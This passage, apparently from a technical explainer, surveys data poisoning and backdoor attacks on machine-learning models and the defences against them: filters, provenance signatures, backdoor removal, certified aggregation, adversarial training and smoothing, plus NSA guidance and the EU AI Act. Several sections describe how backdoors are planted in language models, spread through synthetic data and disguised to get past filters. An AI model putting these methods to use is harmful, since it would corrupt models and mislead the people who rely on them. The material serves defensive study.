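The attacker can raise a by adding more poison, but the developer controls q by writing the questions. Even if a reaches 100%, the result can't exceed q. For a backdoor, q is normally close to zero because ordinary questions don't contain the trigger.

A small share of a dataset can still be a large number of examples. In one dataset of 939,343 questions, 0.24% is about 2,250, and Souly and colleagues needed fewer than 100 to plant a backdoor in GPT-3.5. Their result may not carry over, because changing a model's opinions about a politician is a different goal from making it respond to a rare trigger. But a developer who generates a million answers should test the model she trains on them before treating 0.24% as harmless.

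The protection also depends on generating the data from questions unrelated to the poison. When a developer has a model rewrite web pages, every poisoned page is relevant to the poison. That may be why rewriting preserved about two-thirds of the false claims in Graf and colleagues' experiment.

Liang and colleagues then designed an attack to spread through synthetic data by making the poisoned model insert the attacker's content into answers to unrelated questions. In many settings, more than half of the synthetic answers contained this content, and in one setting 88% did. Models trained on these answers behaved about as badly as the poisoned model. The poisoned model sometimes became less responsive to the backdoor, but combining the new attack with an ordinary one largely fixed this.

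This attack is much easier for a person to notice. If half the answers contain the same irrelevant content, a developer who reads ten at random will almost certainly see it. Detecting the poison earlier, in the data that trained the first model, is harder. A filter that looked for sudden changes in how predictable the text was caught 87% of the examples in a crude version of the attack, but only about 30% after the researchers disguised the inserted text. It also wrongly flagged about 14% of clean examples.

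### Answers that can be verified

Solver data is unusual because developers can check nearly everything in it. Each record contains a problem and an answer, and developers can use the problem's equations to check whether the answer is valid and, for convex problems, whether it is the best possible. They don't need to trust the solver, the transfer to Python or the person who uploaded the file. They can check some synthetic text almost as thoroughly, by running a computer program against tests or comparing the solution of a mathematics problem with a known result. However, tests can miss security flaws, and a solution can reach the correct result through bad reasoning.

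A dataset of correct answers can still leave out important cases. If an attacker deletes every record with high demand, the remaining records are all valid, but the proxy will not have learned how to handle high demand. Researchers can create the same gap by accident. Klamkin and colleagues criticise OPFData for varying each demand figure independently, because the changes mostly cancel out in the total. On a grid with 673 equal loads, each varying by up to 20%, total demand is within about 1% of its average in 95% of samples. The PGLearn datasets avoid this by also raising or lowering all the loads together. A developer can find such gaps by comparing the range of total demand in the dataset with the range on the real grid.

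Verification also covers only the part of an example that has a right answer. In Liang and colleagues' attack, a response could solve a mathematics problem correctly and still contain an unrelated false claim. A film review, a political opinion or a list of random numbers has no correct answer to check against. For such text, the developer has to rely on what she knows about the model that wrote it and that model's training data, and she may know very little if the model is another company's.

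## What can be checked and repaired before and after deployment

The power-balance check can prove that a solver's record is wrong, but most training data comes with no equations to test it against. A developer can still record where the examples came from, discard those that look odd and, if poisoned examples get through, try to repair the model. The operator of a deployed model has to judge each input as it arrives, usually without knowing who sent it or why.

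### Hashes and signatures

A hash reveals that a file has changed, but an intruder who changes the file can often replace the published hash too. A digital signature makes this harder because the publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder can't produce a valid signature for the altered file.

Under the NSA's guidance, digital signatures protect provenance, the record of where data came from and who has changed it. The publisher signs the original dataset, and anyone who revises it signs the revision. The entries go into a ledger that people can add to but not edit, so a cropped image becomes a new entry beside the old one. Before each training run, the developer checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, she stops the run and audits the whole database. When she finds a bad example,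 she can use the ledger to find who supplied it and what else they supplied.

A signature, like a plain hash, can prove that the data has not changed since the publisher signed it, but not that the data was sound at the time. Similarly, the NSA says that content credentials, which are signed records of a photograph or video's origin and editing, cannot show on their own whether the content is true.

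Signed hashes would catch an image that the buyer of an expired domain changed after the publisher listed it, but not a false Wikipedia edit already in the snapshot. Crawled pages have no approved original to sign, and legitimate pages change often. The NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if they appear together on many websites. That would defeat an attacker with one domain, but could fail against the Pravda network, which publishes the same stories on about 150 domains.

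### Filtering out odd examples

Since signatures can't show that an example is sound, developers also filter out unusual examples. Koh and colleagues tested five automatic filters in 2018. Two removed examples far from the average of their class. Of the other three, one removed examples far from their nearest neighbours, one removed examples that a model trained on the whole dataset fitted badly, and one removed examples that did not share the data's main patterns of variation.

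The threshold detector shows how poison can get past such filters. Its poisoned training data contains the genuine readings 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9 and three planted 10s. A nearest-neighbour filter would remove genuine readings first, because each is 1 away from its nearest neighbour, while each 10 has another 10 at distance zero. Measuring the distance from the class average doesn't help either, because the poison has moved the average of the "normal" group to 6, which is 5 away from the genuine 1 but only 4 away from each 10.

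Few real attackers could supply half of a class. Koh and colleagues limited their attackers to 3% of the data, which is too little to move the averages far. They treated each filter based on averages as a constraint and searched for the most harmful examples that would still pass. They placed the poisoned examples close together to get past the nearest-neighbour filter. With the filters running, the attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

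The attacker in these experiments had unusual advantages, since he knew the clean training data, the defender's training procedure and the test examples, and the classifiers were linear. None of the older attacks that the researchers tried, most of which were designed without regard to filters, got past them, so a filter is worth having against a careless attacker. Koh and colleagues also found that increasing regularisation, a common precaution, can make a model easier to poison. Regularisation limits how strongly a model can respond to any single example, so the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples and confine its errors to them.

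Backdoors are harder to filter out because they need few examples. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary pattern in the data. For example, if a model switches to German after a certain rare phrase, the phrase may be an attacker's trigger or the name of a German magazine.

### Removing a backdoor from a trained model

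A developer who knows which examples are poisoned can delete them and retrain. Vassilev and colleagues describe poison forensics, which traces an error made in use back to the training examples responsible. But retraining a large language model from scratch is very expensive, and a company that downloaded its model may not have the training data. Several groups have therefore tried to remove backdoors from the finished model.

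Removing a backdoor now works well in experiments if the defender knows the trigger. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, averaged a poisoned model's internal activations over responses to prompts with the trigger and, separately, to prompts without it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents the backdoor. Their method edits the model's weights so that the edited layers no longer write anything in that direction. It needs no further training and no access to the poisoned data.

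The backdoor's direction overlapped with the directions involved in refusing harmful requests. Removing only the backdoor's direction made the model more willing to help with such requests, so the researchers held four refusal directions fixed while removing it. Their method had the lowest average attack success rate of the defences they compared, and a rate of 0% on backdoors that insert malicious code. The work is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

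*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a similar success with models that fill in missing words in any order rather than from left to right. The defenders found the trigger themselves, then used it to retrain part of the model on 512 ordinary prompts. Average attack success fell from 95% to 1%, and the models' usefulness score hardly changed. An attacker can try to hide the trigger by training the model to react less visibly to it, but in one test this cut the attack's success from 82% to 6%.

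Defenders often don't know the trigger, or even whether there is one. Kim and colleagues note that methods that don't require knowing the trigger work on some models and attacks but not others. A newer idea is to remove an unknown backdoor by removing a known one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and eight backdoors, each triggered by three rare words. The backdoors made the models switch to French or German, write in capitals, describe everything as a disaster, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". The researchers removed one backdoor at a time by training the model on text in which ordinary sentences followed the trigger.

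In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor left the French one almost intact, and the two fixed-sentence backdoors generally survived the removal of any other kind. Training on similar text without triggers removed no backdoors within the 20 steps tested. In models that had learned the French and German backdoors during pretraining, removing either one also removed the other.

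A defender could therefore plant her own backdoor, remove it, and hope that this also removes an attacker's backdoor. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also proposes this procedure. However, all eight triggers in the experiment looked alike, so the models may have learned only to ignore three odd words in a row, which would not help against a trigger such as a file path. Bouger and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the method could design a backdoor that it would not remove.

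Even a removal that seems complete may not last. *SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for making language models forget things, concludes that the forgetting is often superficial and that forgotten material can return after fine-tuning on harmless data. The survey mostly concerns unwanted knowledge, so it doesn't establish whether backdoors return as easily. The repair also needs its own training data, and *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) describes an attacker who plants a new backdoor by poisoning that data.

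### A defence with a proof

Unlike these methods, which guarantee nothing, a certified defence comes with a proof that no attack below a stated size can change a given prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gave the first such proof for attackers who can add or delete any training examples.

The developer splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the k models vote on every input. A hash of each example decides which part it goes into. The hash must depend only on the example, because otherwise an attacker could add one example and shift thousands of others into different parts. With such a hash, one added example affects only one part's model and changes at most one vote.

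If the winning label has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction can't change unless the attacker adds or deletes more than

r = (n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded down

examples. The division by two is there because a model that changes sides takes a vote from the winner and may give it to the runner-up. A lead of 32 votes therefore withstands 16 poisoned examples, or 15 if a tie would go to the runner-up. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, since it deletes one example and adds another.

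The guarantee gets larger with more models, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of objects and animals (CIFAR-10) and images of German traffic signs (GTSRB). "Median guarantee" is the number of added or deleted examples at which half of the test images are still certain to get the right label.

| Dataset | Training images | Models (k) | Median guarantee | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
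|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 77.0% | 95.9% |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 49.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 56.4% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 35.2% | 55.7% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 73.9% | 89.2% |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 35.6% | 55.9% |

Digits are easy enough to classify that a model can learn something from 20 of them. On the photographs and traffic signs, using more models weakened the guarantee because the models became too inaccurate for their predictions to agree.

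The method does much better against an attacker who can change only labels, such as a dishonest labelling firm. Because the images can be trusted, every model can learn from all of them and take only the labels from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the median prediction was guaranteed to stay the same with up to 392 labels changed, and accuracy was 89%.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the proof also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger would not fool models trained on clean data. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) extends the method by using each example in several models, in a fixed arrangement that enlarges the guarantee. There may be little more to gain, since *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that,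 if its unproven conjecture is right, both methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible.

A language model developer would want protection against at least 250 poisoned documents, which requires a lead of about 500 votes. She would need at least 500 models, and if she trained only that many, they would all have to agree. If she split the 260 billion tokens of the largest dataset in Souly and colleagues' experiments into 500 parts, each model would learn from 520 million tokens, less than a twentieth of what their smallest model normally got. She would also have to run all 500 of these poor models to produce each answer. Voting also works much better for choosing between ten labels than for open-ended writing, where two good models rarely produce the same sentence.

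### Adversarial training

For operational data, the best-known defence is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues put the evasion attacker's search for the most harmful change δ inside the training run:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

For each training example, the program finds the most harmful change it can, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered example. If the search takes ten steps, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

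Suppose the threshold detector's developer expects attackers to lower hostile readings by up to 1.1. She trains on 5.9, 6.9 and 7.9 instead of 7, 8 and 9, which moves the threshold from 5 to 4.45. The detector now catches the hostile 6 that an attacker had lowered to 4.9. But it also flags harmless readings between 4.45 and 5, and it still misses a hostile 6 if an attacker can lower it by 1.6.

Vassilev and colleagues report that adversarial training usually makes even large networks less accurate on ordinary inputs, and that the protection depends on how strong the attacks in training were. The developer also has to choose in advance which kinds of changes to the input the model will be trained to withstand. Training against faint noise on every pixel, for example, does not teach a model to withstand a sticker on an object.

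### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training offers no proof, because the search during training may have missed the worst change. Randomised smoothing does offer one. The operator adds random noise to an input many times, has the model classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the second most common. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 that the smoothed answer stays the same for every change to the input that is shorter than

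R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)].

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 for a probability of 0.5, about 1 for 0.84 and about 2.33 for 0.99.

If the threshold detector receives a reading of 6 and σ is 1, about 84% of the noisy copies reach the original threshold of 5. The radius is then ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1, which is the distance from 6 to the threshold. The attacker's change of 1.1 is just outside this radius.

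The radius is small for images. Suppose a colour picture has 224 by 224 pixels with brightness values from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and the model gives the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies. The radius is then about 1.16. A change of that length, spread evenly over the picture's 150,528 values, alters each by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, which is outside the guarantee. A sticker changes many pixels and is far outside it.

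More noise would give a larger radius if p_A stayed the same, but p_A usually falls because the noise obscures the image. The operator has to estimate p_A by running the model on noisy copies of the input. To be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.99, she needs about 690 copies that all get the same answer. Smoothing works for models trained on large image collections, according to Vassilev and colleagues, though only some inputs get a certificate. Formal verification, which uses logic to check every permitted change, can give exact guarantees but is too slow for large networks.

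Defences without proofs have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one group that got past ten methods for detecting altered inputs and another that broke thirteen published defences. They still consider making a model both robust and accurate an open problem. Adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with the defence in mind, have also defeated many published defences for language models. One common protection is a second model that screens a chatbot's inputs or outputs, but it may fail on the same inputs as the chatbot.

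### Time, false alarms and recovery

Proofs therefore give stronger guarantees for operational data than for training data, although they cover only very small changes. In other respects, training data is easier to protect, partly because the developer has more time. If a better filter appears next year, she can run it on the same files before training the next version. A bank can also recheck its stored payments later, but by then the fraudulent ones have gone through.

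A filter's mistakes also do less harm in training data than in operational data. Suppose a filter catches 90% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned, it would flag 2.6 million clean documents and miss 25 poisoned ones. The developer could discard everything it flagged and lose only 1% of her data. Souly and colleagues' gibberish attack already failed with 100 documents, so it would probably fail with 25. A bank that used an equally accurate filter on a million payments a day would reject about 10,000 honest customers' payments daily.

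The calculation holds only if the attacker doesn't react. He can write 2,500 documents instead of 250, or revise them against similar filters until most pass. The filter that Liang and colleagues tried missed most of their poison after they disguised it.

In the short run, it is easier to recover from an attack through operational data than from one through training data. A bank can reverse a disguised payment and block the account without changing the model, although the same disguise may work again. To repair a poisoned model, the developer needs a provenance record to find the bad examples or, for a large language model, a way to edit out the backdoor. If she doesn't know the trigger, she can't be sure the backdoor is gone, because she can't test the model with it.

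### Guidance and law

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, helped write the NSA's guidance and announced it on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*. The announcement urges defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. Besides using signatures and a provenance ledger, developers should, according to the guidance, clean their data before every training run, including fine-tuning, and protect user feedback as strictly as any other training data. Buyers of datasets and models should consider demanding a formal certificate that the supplier knows of no compromised data in them. The guidance describes filtering at web scale as only "a best-effort endeavor", and advises organisations that can't check web-crawled data properly not to use it for now.

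Two pieces of its advice fit the evidence badly. It recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. This works for a detector that takes averages, but in Souly and colleagues' experiments extra clean text did not protect a model against a backdoor. It also suggests that a slow decline in performance is more likely to be natural drift, while an abrupt decline is more likely to be an attack. Huang and colleagues poisoned their network detector by increasing the extra traffic by a few per cent a week, which this rule would probably classify as drift.

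The guidance covers data used to "train and operate" AI systems but includes little about evasion. None of the five measures it lists against adversarial attacks checks the inputs to a finished model. Elsewhere it recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, mainly to detect drift.

NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, covers both kinds of data more evenly. It is voluntary and describes what each defence can and can't do. For generative models, it suggests filtering the data and verifying downloads against the publisher's hashes. It also suggests treating the model as an untrusted component, so that the rest of the system limits the damage from a bad output, whether the attack came through the training data or a prompt.

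Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will make some of this compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Providers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not rank these threats or prescribe a technique. Providers of systems that keep learning after deployment must also reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
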